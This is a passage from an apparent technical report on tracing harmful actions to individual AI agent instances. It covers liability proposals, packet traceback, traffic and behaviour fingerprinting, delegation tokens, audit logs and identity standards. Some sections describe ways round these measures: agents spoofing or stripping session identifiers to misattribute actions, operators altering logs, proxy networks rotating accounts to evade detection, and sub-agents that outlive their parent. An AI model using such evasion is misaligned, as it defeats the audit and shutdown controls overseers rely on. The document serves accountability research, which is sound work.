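Arbel and colleagues want the law to solve this problem, which they call thin identification. They argue that a court cannot consider whether someone was negligent until it knows whose AI acted. They expect people to resist, because even careful users have a reason to keep their agents hard to trace: being traceable means being liable. It is also far easier to start another AI instance than to steal a person's identity or set up a false company.

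Arbel and colleagues also argue that finding the human is not enough. If a Wal-Mart employee murdered people and the law could punish only Wal-Mart, it could not deter the person best able to prevent the crime. Wal-Mart can't watch every employee all the time, and people who use AI agents can't check every decision either, since the point of an agent is to save them that work. They conclude that the law must also give AI agents their own reasons to behave, for example by taking away money or computing power that the agents need for their goals. They assume that agents pursue goals and adapt when incentives change, but not that agents are conscious.

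Penalties of this kind work only if they fall on the right agent, which is why Arbel and colleagues want thick identification as well. They illustrate this with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's misdeeds, and the law has to treat the two as a single agent and punish both.

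A thick agent is a group of AI systems that share goals, and it need not correspond to a single instance. The contractor's 200 instances might form one thick agent, or several if their goals conflict. Nobody can observe those goals directly, and different goals can produce similar behaviour. A group may also include models from several companies, have its members replaced one by one, or exist for only a few minutes.

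Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, to get around these difficulties. It is owned by humans and run by AIs, and it can hold property, make contracts and be sued. A public registry lists its owners. An AI manager holds the company's secret cryptographic key and can issue limited tokens to other AIs, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. Anyone dealing with these AIs can check their tokens against the registry. Whatever an AI does with a valid token counts as the A-corp's own act, and the company cannot plead that a subordinate exceeded its orders.

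This would identify a responsible owner quite well. If the contractor's agents belonged to an A-corp, the retailer could trace the deletion to that company and its owners, although limited liability would normally limit the owners' losses to what they had invested. The tokens would identify the instance only if each instance had its own. Arbel and colleagues don't require this, because they want outsiders to be able to deal with an A-corp without counting the AIs inside it.

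The case for thick identification is more speculative. Arbel and colleagues predict that AI managers will share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because others would waste the company's resources. A-corps that choose badly will run out of money, so the survivors should behave like single agents with consistent goals. Nobody has tested this, and victims would bear some of the losses when A-corps fail. The scheme also misses agents that operate without an A-corp, so Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require agents that deal with the public to register and businesses to check their credentials.

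### Is it enough to find the responsible party?

One view is that an investigation can stop once it reaches a person or organisation that the law can hold to account. Arbel and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jack Balkin, for whom the key question is "how to allocate rights and duties among human beings" when AI causes injuries. Existing law fits this view. As O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out, the law places duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. (He regards this as an obstacle to his own proposal, which is that agents should refuse to break the law.)

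There are also good practical reasons to stop there. The contractor can pay compensation, and it can shut down all 200 instances without knowing which one went wrong. Courts already hold companies responsible when nobody knows which employee was at fault. The threat of liability also gives the contractor, which has the best records, a reason to find the faulty instance. When the cause is diffuse, there may be no single faulty instance to find. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest assigning responsibility to particular roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend on finding one decisive agent afterwards.

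Some people also fear that holding AIs legally responsible could let humans escape responsibility. Waltermann, writing in *Technology and Regulation*, considers this a misconception. The Wal-Mart example supports her view, because an employee's guilt doesn't automatically excuse the employer.

The opposing view is that someone has to identify the instance, because assigning liability doesn't repair anything. A full shutdown interrupts useful work and may not stop the harm, since Reid and colleagues warn that sub-agents can keep running unnoticed after their parent stops. To be sure of a complete shutdown, the contractor needs a list of every instance, including those started by other instances.

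The instance's record of what it read and did is also the best evidence of the cause. If a misleading document caused the deletion, the contractor can remove the document and restart that one run. If the cause was an instruction that all 200 instances share, restarting one run won't fix the problem. The contractor can tell which cause it was only by comparing the faulty instance's record with those of the other instances.

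Innocent users of a shared credential have the most to lose when an action is traced only to that credential. If two firms share a login and the retailer disables it, the firm that did nothing wrong loses access too. Here the retailer can't identify the responsible firm without first learning which firm's instance sent the request.

The disagreement therefore depends mainly on how many principals share the credential and how much is lost in a full shutdown. If a single contractor is behind the login, the retailer can reasonably identify only the contractor, demand compensation and insist that the deletions stop. The contractor must investigate further, because it needs to find the fault before it can safely restart the work.

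### Choosing the level for each response

How far an investigation must go depends on what the planned response acts on and who else relies on it. If the response would hurt too many innocent users, the investigator needs to identify more precisely who or what was responsible, or choose a different response.

| Response | What to identify | Risk of acting on less |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke a key | The credential in the victim's log | Revoking the wrong key leaves the agent's access intact |
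| Stop a run | The agent instance and any sub-agents it started | The operator stops every run, or leaves the harmful one going |
| Sue | The operator, or another person or organisation with legal responsibility | The claim fails because it names the wrong party |
| Correct a model | The model version, and the instance's record showing that the model was at fault | The developer changes a model when the fault lay in the operator's instructions |

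The retailer can revoke the contractor's key immediately, using only its own log. That suits an emergency, when more deletions may follow within minutes. If the retailer needs the other 199 instances to keep working, it has to ask the contractor which one to stop. Suing requires only the contractor's name, which the retailer already has. Correcting the model takes the most evidence, because the developer needs to see what the instance read before the deletion and, ideally, whether the same model repeats the mistake when given the same context.

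## Which traceback assumptions hold for agents

Stopping one faulty run without stopping the other 199 requires telling the contractor's instances apart. Savage and colleagues built packet marking on eight assumptions about attackers and networks. Several still hold for agents that share a credential and a gateway, but investigators can no longer rely on them to find the sender.

### The eight assumptions

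| Assumption | Agents behind one gateway |
|---|---|
| Attackers may send any packet | Holds for a request's contents, but hardly for its address |
| Attackers may cooperate | Holds |
| Attackers may know they are being traced | Holds if the operator is hostile |
| Packets may be lost or arrive out of order | No longer matters |
| Attackers send many packets | Fails |
| Routes are fairly stable | No longer matters |
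| Routers have little spare capacity | Fails, which helps the investigator |
| Routers are mostly not compromised | Holds for routers, but may fail for the gateway |

IP traceback assumes that an attacker can generate any packet. The retailer's database accepts commands only over a two-way connection, so a sender with a false address could not delete anything. But whoever writes the request can still put anything in it, including a false name for the agent.

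**Cooperation.** Instances can combine to do harm without planning to, for example when one carries out a task that another gave it.

**Knowledge of the trace.** An instance that deletes a record by mistake isn't trying to hide, but a hostile operator may be. The retailer can't tell at first whether a deletion was accidental, so it should expect evasion.

TCP resends lost packets and puts all packets in order, so the database normally receives the whole command. Missing log entries and disagreeing clocks are more serious problems for this investigation.

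**Many packets.** Marking relies on a flood of packets, but a deletion command is a line or two of text. Prompts to language models can be just as small. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sent 60 test prompts to various models, and each prompt fitted into one packet. If the gateway sends a dozen packets in all to open the connection, send the deletion and close the connection, that is far too few for the compressed marking scheme, which needs at least 80 fragments to rebuild a route of ten routers.

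Savage and colleagues saw that their method might not work if a single packet could disable a machine, but added that the attacker would still have to keep sending packets to keep it down. An agent that deletes one of the retailer's records doesn't have to do anything more to keep it deleted.

**Stable routes.** Savage and colleagues cited measurements showing that packets very rarely take many different paths within the few seconds of a trace. The route from the gateway to the database may be just as stable, but the retailer already knows where it starts. The path is less stable behind the gateway, where a harness can restart an instance or move it to another machine.

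**Router capacity.** Savage and colleagues had to use tiny packet marks and keep no records on the router. They noted that much simpler schemes would be possible if routers had spare capacity, and the contractor's gateway probably has it. If each of the 200 instances sends one request a second, the gateway handles about 17 million requests a day. At a kilobyte each, a full log takes 17 gigabytes, compared with about 34 terabytes for a day of packet fingerprints on a large router. The gateway could record every request in full, along with the instance that sent it.

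**Honest routers.** The operator controls the gateway and the harness, and an investigator depends on them much as a flood victim depended on routers. The contractor has probably made an honest mistake, so its records are good evidence, but a hostile operator could change or delete its own. Savage and colleagues treated a compromised router as equivalent to an attacker, because it can erase the marks of every router before it. They warned that the assumption of honest routers would need revisiting if networks designed to hide routes became popular. Chocron and colleagues, who trace agents through model providers' logs, expect no cooperation from the operator. They trust the provider instead, and don't consider a provider that colludes with the operator.

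### Why marks added after the gateway can't single out an instance

Router marks on packets help distinguish attackers in different places, because their packets pass through different routers. Packets from the contractor's 200 instances all pass through the same routers after the gateway, so marks from those routers don't show which instance sent a packet.

The argument against marking in this case runs as follows:

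1. Requests from all 200 instances leave through one gateway with the same address and credential, and take the same route to the database.
2. A router on that route decides whether to mark a packet, and what to write, using only its own data, a random number and the packet itself.
3. If two instances send identical packets, any given mark is therefore equally likely for both.
4. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence changes the odds between two suspects only if it is more likely under one than under the other.
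5. So the marks leave the odds between any two instances unchanged.

In symbols, let M be the marks that arrive, and let i and j be two instances. Bayes' rule gives

P(i | M) / P(j | M) = P(i) / P(j) × P(M | i) / P(M | j)

The left side is the odds between the two instances after the retailer has seen the marks. The first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand, and by premise 3 the second fraction is 1. If the retailer has no other evidence, the probability for each instance stays at 1 in 200.

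More packets don't help, because the second fraction is still 1 after a million packets. But if each packet carried an independent clue that was even 10% more likely to come from the guilty instance than from a given innocent one, 100 packets would multiply the odds in favor of the guilty instance over the innocent one by almost 14,000.

Premise 3 is limited to identical packets because some marks depend on the packet's contents. Song and Perrig's authentication codes, for example, are computed using the packet's source and destination addresses. The retailer can read those addresses anyway, so it learns nothing more about the sender from the code.

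The same reasoning applies to router messages and hash-based logs from beyond the gateway, but not to marks made inside the contractor's network before the traffic merges. If the 200 instances run on ten machines with 20 on each, a mark that reliably identifies the machine raises the chance that each instance on it is the source from 1 in 200 to 1 in 20. Savage and colleagues suggested that the first router could sometimes record the port a packet came in through, but they didn't work out the design. The port would help identify the machine, but not which instance on it sent the packet.

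### Marks end where a new connection begins

A mark made inside the contractor's network also has to survive the gateway. A gateway that only rewrites addresses forwards the same packets, so the marks may stay in place. But many companies use a proxy, which reads each request and resends it in new packets over its own connection, so the marks are lost. The proxy may also send several instances' requests over one connection, in which case even the source port in the retailer's log doesn't distinguish the instances.

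Savage and colleagues proposed a remedy for a similar break, which occurs when a server answers a forged request and its reply reaches the victim. The server could copy the marks from the request into the reply so that the victim could trace the whole path. The longer path might have too many hops for the small field that counts them. A proxy could copy marks in the same way if its owner were willing.

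Web requests already have a standard way to pass on their origin. *Forwarded HTTP Extension* (Petersson and Nilsson, 2014) defines a header in which a proxy can disclose "information lost in the proxying process", such as the address the request came from. Each proxy in a chain can add its own entry. The recipient has to trust the proxies, since any sender can write such a header, and even a truthful entry may identify only a machine rather than an individual agent.

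The harness also interrupts the trail of packets. If one instance asks another to delete a record, no packet travels from the first instance to the database, so packet marks cannot connect the deletion to the first instance.

### What timing can add

The argument above concerns only what routers add. Requests may still differ between instances in timing, contents or the behaviour they reveal, and some of those differences may pass through the gateway. Recent research shows that such clues can be strong, but it has mostly used them to identify kinds of agent rather than individual instances.

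Encryption hides the contents of packets but not their size, direction or timing. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, used these features to identify which of 50 agent applications a person was using. An agent that generates an image, for instance, sends some text, pauses and then produces a large burst. Their classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.866 out of 1. Pouryousef and colleagues identified with 97.7% accuracy which of ten models had answered a prompt, relying mainly on the bursts in which the answer arrived. When they varied the number of models in another test, accuracy fell from 98.5% with five to 92% with 20.

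Both methods need a view of the traffic before it merges. Zhang and colleagues place their observer between the user and the agent. Pouryousef and colleagues assume that the observer can correctly separate the traffic into individual interactions. That would be hard for an observer outside a gateway, where encrypted requests from 200 instances are mixed together. The retailer has a further problem, because it doesn't see the model calls at all.

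Suppose it could somehow overcome this, and that the contractor ran 150 instances on one model and 50 on another. If a test that is right 95% of the time indicates that the deletion came from the second model, the chance that one of those 50 instances sent it rises from 25% to 86%, and the chance for each of them from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 58. If all 200 run on the same model, as in the original example, the chance for each stays at 1 in 200.

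An experiment by Pouryousef and colleagues is closer to the contractor's situation because all its agents ran on the same model. The agents worked in teams on ten kinds of task, and one agent's traffic was enough to identify its team's task 66.5% or 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised. An observer who can isolate one agent's traffic can therefore use it to tell apart instances that do different work. Traffic would be much less useful for telling apart 40 instances that all merge duplicates.

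### What behaviour can add

A website can watch a visiting agent more closely than an observer on the network can. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong et al., 2026) compared six agent products, each of which visited a test site 30 times, with 30 people and three ordinary web crawlers. Request timing alone identified the visitor with 85.7% accuracy over a complete session, but the F1 score was only about 0.3 after the first few requests. Mouse movements and keystrokes separated the six products and the people perfectly, even though the Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had almost identical network traffic.

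These results come from one controlled site, and Kang and colleagues did not test whether their classifier still works on later versions of the agents. The more basic limit is that two agents with the same software and decision process count as the same system. The retailer's database also wouldn't record mouse movements.

One of their clues might separate copies of the same agent. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it lists the ciphers it can use in order of preference. In Chromium-based browsers, this order depends on whether the computer has hardware support for a common cipher, so it probably reflects the machine more than the agent. If the contractor's instances were split evenly between the two kinds of machine, the order would halve the candidate set. This works only if the encrypted connection runs unbroken from the instance to the retailer, because if a proxy opens the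 connection, the retailer sees the proxy's list instead.

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, kept the harness fixed and tried to identify which of 14 models was driving it. They gave the agents research and shopping tasks on real websites and recorded their clicks, scrolls, keystrokes and pauses. The best-identified model reached an F1 score of 96%, but a classifier needs a fairly long session to do well:

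| Events observed | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.72 |
| Complete session | 0.75 |

Random delays between actions made a classifier trained on ordinary sessions much worse, because it relied mainly on timing. After Lugoloobi and colleagues retrained it on delayed sessions, it relied more on what the agents did and largely recovered. Changing the harness had a larger effect, and a classifier trained on the old harness did little better than guessing on the new one. This kind of fingerprint identifies a combination of model and harness, and the contractor's 200 instances share both.

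An investigator can also provoke behaviour that helps identify an agent's model. *AgentTrace* (2026) describes test inputs that make an agent's program fail, and identifies the model from how the agent repairs it. The method reached an F1 score of 0.96 even when the agents posed as other models. Models from the same family often failed in the same way at first and could be told apart only by their repairs. Two instances of the same model would tend to make similar repairs as well.

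### What the contents of a request can add

The published work that comes closest to telling apart agents on the same model compares their conversations. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tests whether two conversations came from agents with the same system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. It measures success by AUC, the chance that a matching pair scores higher than a non-matching pair, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For prompts the classifier had never seen, the AUC was 0.77 with one pair of conversations and 0.94 with 50 conversations per agent.

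With 50 conversations per agent, one setting of the classifier recognises 76% of matches and wrongly accepts 7.3% of non-matches. If all 200 instances had different prompts, it would wrongly match about 15 innocent ones. White and colleagues define an agent as a model together with its system prompt, so 200 instances with the same model and prompt count as one agent, and the method cannot distinguish between them.

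A simpler clue, which customers each instance was assigned, may be much stronger. Suppose the contractor gave each instance its own list of customers. The deletion request identifies the customer, so the contractor can look up which instance had that customer on its list. If the lists are equally long and a faulty instance goes outside its own list in one deletion out of ten, picking a customer at random, there is a 90% chance that the request came from the instance assigned that customer. One request is enough, but only if the contractor kept the lists. If instances take the next free task from a common queue instead, the contractor needs a record of which instance took each task.

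Someone who observes the instances before their traffic merges can make such a record. A program on the contractor's machines could log which process opened each connection. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) examines this kind of monitoring and notes that it can't detect agents that run inside virtual machines or containers, or entirely in the cloud. A proxy that handles the agents' messages can log more than packets. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) uses a proxy that records prompts, tool calls and times to link attacks by one outsider on several of an organisation's agents. Identifying sessions with a common attacker is a different task from finding one faulty instance, but the same log could help with both.

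An operator can also make agents distinguishable when they otherwise would not be. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to hide a code in an agent's choices, so that a verifier who pools enough steps can identify the owner. A single action, such as one deletion, would not be enough to read the code.

### Sixteen million exchanges through 24,000 accounts

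A large real case of mixing came to light in February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Training a weaker model on a stronger one's output, called distillation, is common and legitimate, but Anthropic said these campaigns broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. According to Fortune (2026), it claimed that the laboratories got round this through proxy services that resell access to Western models.

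By Anthropic's count, the laboratories made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of nearly 700 per account. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. One proxy network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers to make detection harder. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

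The contractor has many senders behind one account. A proxy network like this also spreads one sender over many accounts, and an account may serve several customers. Finding an account therefore doesn't show who sent a given request, and closing it may cut off someone uninvolved in the campaign.

Anthropic nevertheless said it had traced each campaign to a laboratory with high confidence. It cited correlations between network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It also used public information about the laboratories. A single request might look harmless, but Anthropic saw a pattern of tens of thousands of variations on the same narrow subjects, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

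This is consistent with the argument about marks. Anthropic received the requests after the proxies had mixed them, but it relied on features the requests had before mixing and on information from elsewhere. It could also combine weak clues from millions of exchanges, whereas the retailer has only one deletion. Anthropic was looking for organisations, and although it said it had traced accounts to particular researchers in DeepSeek's case, it did not claim to have identified the individual programs that sent the requests.

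Outsiders can't easily judge how accurate the attribution was. Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the underlying records, and it used the findings to argue for export controls that it already supported. It also gave no false positive rate, so readers can't tell how many of the 16 million exchanges came from the proxies' other customers.

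## Identifiers attached to each agent's actions

Anthropic had to combine clues from millions of exchanges because nothing in a request reliably showed which laboratory had sent it. The contractor can tell its 200 instances apart much more easily, since it runs the harness they all work in. The harness can add an identifier to each request before the traffic merges at the gateway, and the retailer can log that identifier with the command.

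Routers marked packets at random because they had only about 16 bits to write in. Web requests have more room, since many web servers accept about 8,000 characters of headers, the lines of text that begin a request. W3C Trace Context, a common standard for following a request through several services, uses a 55-character header that includes a 128-bit number for the whole task. If the contractor's harness drew a new random 128-bit number for each of its 17 million requests a day, the chance of any two matching within ten years would be less than one in 100 quadrillion.

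Every action can therefore carry a complete identifier, and one request is enough for a trace. A harness could mark only a random sample of requests, but leaving 55 characters out of the others would save almost nothing. The nearest equivalent in IP traceback is deterministic packet marking, in which the first router marks every packet. Headers also last longer than packet marks, because a proxy that resends a request in new packets normally copies the headers unless its owner has configured it to remove them.

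### Tokens that name the user and the agent

Many services already use OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. The program receives a token, a signed statement of what it may do and until when. An extension called RFC 8693 lets a program exchange one token for another and provides separate fields for the user and the actor, the program acting for the user.

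Suppose Dana, who works for the contractor, asks agent 17 to merge duplicate records, and agent 17 leaves the deletions to a sub-agent, 17b.

1. Dana approves the task. The contractor's authorization server, which issues tokens, gives agent 17 a token that names Dana as the user and agent 17 as the actor. The token allows it to read, merge and delete records.
2. Agent 17 starts 17b. The harness sends the server agent 17's token and another that identifies 17b. In return, the server issues a new token for 17b that allows only deletions and expires at 10:30.
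3. Sub-agent 17b sends the database a deletion request with this token. The database checks the signature, the expiry time and the permission. It then deletes the record and logs what the token contained.

In simplified form, the token for 17b looks like this:

```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-17b",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-17" }
  },
  "aud": "retailer-database",
  "scope": "delete",
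  "exp": "10:30"
}
```

The first line gives the user. The outer "act" field gives the current actor, and the nested one gives the previous actor. The last three lines limit the token to one service, one kind of action and one time period. The retailer learns from a single request that 17b deleted the record, that agent 17 had delegated the work and that Dana had asked for it.

Under RFC 8693, a service bases its access decision on the user and the current actor, and earlier actors are listed only for information. So if the server recorded the wrong parent for agent 17b, the database would still accept the request, and the error might go unnoticed until an investigation.

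This token also doesn't show whether agent 17 ever had permission to delete anything. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a proposed internet standard, argues that each step should only be able to narrow the permissions passed down, but that with existing tokens this often depends on the issuer's policy and the recipient can't check it. When the token comes from another organisation, the recipient must also decide whether to trust that organisation's server, often without an agreement that covers the interaction. The retailer and the contractor could settle this in their contract, but an agent that shops at hundreds of websites has no contract with most of them.

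### A separate key for each instance

A token can name an instance correctly and still mislead an investigator. An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. If another instance on the same machine finds 17b's token in a file and uses it, the retailer's log will show the action as 17b's.

The usual remedy is to tie the credential to a private key that never leaves its owner. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose this for agents in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, where they treat agents as a kind of workload, the industry's term for a running piece of software. Each workload creates its own key and receives a credential that is normally short-lived. It must prove it holds the key whenever it uses the credential, so a copied credential is useless without the key. Kühlewind and Birkholz would also like the credential to show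 that an AI agent is acting, rather than a conventional program or a program operated by a person.

Websites can use keys to recognise agents from companies they have no dealings with. The agent's software signs parts of each web request with a private key, and the website checks the signature against a public key that the agent's company has published. An impostor without the private key can't pass itself off as that company's agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs all its outgoing web requests, and Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth verifies signatures of this kind.

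But a signature distinguishes only between keys. If every copy of an agent signs with the same key, the signature shows which product sent the request but not which copy. The contractor's instances would be as hard to tell apart with one shared signing key as they are with one shared login. Flanagan, a specialist in identity standards, reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that engineers discussed the same confusion in November 2026. OAuth gives each client an identifier, and people have not always been precise about whether it refers to a piece of software or to one running copy.

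Cloud companies have begun to sell identities for agents. Google Cloud's Vertex AI Agent Engine gives each agent its own identity and binds it to a trusted environment, so stolen credentials do not work elsewhere. Such a service would distinguish the contractor's instances only if the contractor set them up as 200 agents rather than as one agent with 200 copies. Sub-agents that exist for only a few seconds also need credentials, so the harness has to issue and cancel those credentials automatically.

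### Following a task from record to record

The token shows who deleted the record and for whom, but not what Dana asked for or what agent 17 told 17b. Those details are in records that different parties keep. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that each record should carry a trace identifier for the whole task, an identifier for the event itself and the identifier of the event that led to it, called its parent. For Dana's task, the records might be:

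| What happened | Who records it | Event | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana asks agent 17 to merge duplicates | The program in which Dana typed the request | int-1 | None |
| Agent 17 gives 17b a list of records to delete | The contractor's harness | del-2 | int-1 |
| Sub-agent 17b deletes a customer's data | The retailer's database | act-3 | del-2 |

The retailer starts from act-3 and follows the parent identifiers back to del-2 and int-1. If the customer was on agent 17's list, the mistake probably came from agent 17 or something it had read. If the customer wasn't on the list, 17b went beyond its task. Kühlewind and Birkholz would also record every change in an agent's permissions, so an investigator could establish what 17b was allowed to do when the deletion happened.

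The paper's example involves three organisations. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without shared identifiers, the user can't work out which agent made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

Companies already pass trace identifiers between services to find out why a program is slow or has failed. These identifiers link the records of one request, but Kühlewind and Birkholz say the existing formats need additions to show who acted, on whose behalf and with what permission.

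The trail also breaks wherever a service doesn't pass it on. In a response to the proposal, Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on chains in which one step uses cookies, API keys or a company's own session tokens. The retailer's database has this problem if it accepts only the service account's password, because the request then has no place for Dana's token. The harness could put the trace identifier in a comment inside the database command. The database would ignore the comment when running the command, but a log of the full command would include it. A comment is easy to forge, so it proves nothing by itself, but the contractor could use it to find the right record directly.

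### What sampling loses

Companies that trace requests often keep only a random sample to save storage. If a system keeps a share s of all actions, choosing each one independently, then the chance that it has recorded at least one of n harmful actions is

1 − (1−s)^n

| Harmful actions | Chance of at least one record if the system keeps 1% | If it keeps 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65% |
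| 100 | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | More than 99.9% |

Sampling works well for finding a slow service because the service causes thousands of similar delays. But the retailer has only one deletion to explain, and with a 1% sample there is a 99% chance that the contractor has no record of it.

The 63% figure for 100 harmful actions may be too high. Many systems decide at the start of a task whether to keep its records and pass that decision along with the trace identifier, so they store either all of the task's records or none. If one task produced all 100 deletions, the chance of a record is still 1%. Letting each service decide independently would avoid this but leave most trails incomplete. If three services each kept records for 1% of requests, all three would have records for only one request in a million.

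The contractor can do better by choosing which actions to record based on the harm they could do. At a kilobyte per request, a 1% sample of its daily traffic takes about 170 megabytes. If one request in 1,000 is a deletion, recording every deletion takes only 17 megabytes. The contractor would also want to know what the instance had read before a deletion, so the harness could keep each task's full record until the task ends, then discard it only if the task involved no deletions. This approach wouldn't help with harm the contractor hadn't anticipated, such as an instance leaking data it had permission to read.

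The effect of sampling also depends on the kind of identifier in the retailer's log. A name such as "agent-17b" still identifies the instance after the contractor has discarded the trace, but a random number is useless once nobody has the record that connects it to an instance.

### Agent sessions in Amazon's audit log

Software engineers often run agents on their laptops under their own logins, so the company's cloud log shows the engineer's name whether the engineer or an agent acted. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) demonstrated a way to tell them apart in CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon Web Services (AWS).

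His method uses information that agents already leave behind. When a coding agent starts another program, it passes on a set of named values called environment variables, and these often include the number of the agent's current session. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and another coding agent, Amp, all do this under different names. The demonstration works as follows:

1. The agent runs a command that needs access to AWS, and this starts a small program that Steele wrote to obtain credentials.
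2. The program looks through its environment variables for an agent's session number.
3. It reports what it found to an identity server. App Attest, a feature that Apple added to the Mac in macOS 27, lets the server verify that the report came from an unaltered copy of the program.
4. The server issues a signed token that gives the engineer's name, the agent's name and the session number.
5. AWS accepts the token and copies these details into CloudTrail next to each action.

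The log entry that Steele published names him as the user and Amp as the agent. It also gives the session number, the laptop's serial number and the kind of evidence behind the identification ("env", for environment variables). An investigator can use the session number to look up the conversation in which the agent decided to act. A company could use the same details to let an engineer open certain files but block the engineer's agent from opening them.

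AWS only recently became able to carry such details into its log, through an improvement to a feature called trusted identity propagation. Steele presents his own program as an illustration. An AI wrote all of its code, and he says he has not reviewed it closely.

### When the reported identifier is false

Apple's check shows that the right program sent the report. It can't show that the environment variables were true, because the agent controls what it passes to the programs it starts. Steele acknowledges that a malicious agent could start the program with a clean environment to hide its connection to the program. CloudTrail would then attribute the agent's actions to the engineer. An agent that knew another session's number could pass that on instead. This would be worse, because the log would attribute the actions to an innocent session and investigators would have no obvious reason to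 look further.

Steele accepts this risk because agents are generally not malicious and don't try to hide, and because his goal is to make everyday operations easier to follow, not to lock agents out. That reasoning works when an instance accidentally deletes the wrong record, since the session number it reports is probably correct. If the agent or its operator is hostile, investigators can't rely on the number.

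The contractor can prevent agents from choosing their own identifiers by running each instance in a container, an isolated environment with its own internal address. The gateway would then add an identifier based on the container a request came from, overwriting any identifier the agent supplied, as the first router does in deterministic packet marking. An agent would have to break out of its container or gain control of the gateway to pass as another instance.

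This protects the retailer from a dishonest agent but not from a dishonest contractor, who controls the gateway. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want somebody other than the agent's operator to keep the records, since an agent's account of itself can't settle a dispute with an outsider. They would have the database record each request as it arrived, not as the agent described it. The most important records would also go into a transparency log, which lets people add entries but not remove them. The log issues a receipt for each entry, so nobody can later deny that the record existed or change it unnoticed.

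A transparency log preserves a record whether or not it is true. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest attaching evidence of what software was running when the record was made. This would expose a modified harness, but not every false input to an unmodified one. They also say their design fails if the service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

### Standards are still drafts

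Identifiers work between organisations only if both sides use the same format. Most of the relevant standards work takes place at the IETF, and much of it is at an early stage. Kühlewind and Birkholz's design is an individual proposal with no formal standing at the IETF, and the field names in its examples are placeholders. The draft's text defines the user as the subject of every token issued for a task, but its sample token lists the agent as the subject. Two companies that read the draft differently could log different parties in the same field.

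In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for a session on whether to form a working group on auditing agents. One objection came from Thomas Fossati, who saw "quite a lot of overlap" (quoted in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, 2026) with existing groups, including the OAuth working group and WIMSE, which works on workload identity. The IETF declined the request in July.

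The session did take place a few months later, at the IETF meeting in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026. The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions and set aside 30 of the 90 minutes for open discussion of what a working group should cover. Speakers also presented the needs of individual users, of companies that let agents set up cloud services, and of people who want to audit spoken and written conversations.

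In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) describes the OAuth working group's online meetings in September on whether OAuth's assumptions still hold when agents act with less human involvement. She cautions that a proposal can be discussed there without being accepted as a standard.

Developers now have several overlapping proposals to choose from. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) lists, among others, an identity management system for AI under development in WIMSE and two separate proposals both called AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the other has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, a different standards body. China's national standards committee for information technology is drafting its own standards, which are to include identifiers for both agent software and individual instances.

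### Should strangers be able to recognise an agent?

The main reason to identify agents is accountability. If an agent spends more than its user allowed or reveals confidential information, someone has to decide who should bear the cost. AI researchers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on safety priorities. They recommended giving agents unique, verifiable identifiers and non-transferable credentials. A service could then check which agent it was dealing with, an investigator could later trace an action to the agent that took it, and an operator could intervene when an agent malfunctioned.

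A persistent identifier, one that stays the same across services and over time, also helps reveal patterns. If an agent places one odd order at each of 50 shops, no shop has much reason to investigate, but the shops can easily see the pattern if they share their records and the same identifier appears in all of them.

Flanagan worries that the shops could use the same identifier to share information about a customer. People may use agents to look for a new job without their employer finding out, to manage an illness, or to navigate websites that their disability makes difficult to use. She points out that an agent's requests can reveal much more than ordinary browsing. Visits to several airline websites suggest that somebody wants to travel, while instructions to an agent might show that the person has a certain medical condition, has a fixed budget and is going to a job interview.

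Kühlewind and Birkholz want more records but share much of this concern. A trace identifier lets an auditor link the records of one task, but any service that sees the identifier can link them too. The list of earlier actors reveals who else took part, and the parent identifiers reveal how the work was organised. They add that people already use data from ordinary tracing systems to profile accounts and scout targets for attacks.

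One answer is to give each service a different identifier for the same instance. The contractor could compute these with a message authentication code, the kind of keyed code that Song and Perrig used to protect packet marks:

identifier = code(secret key, instance, service)

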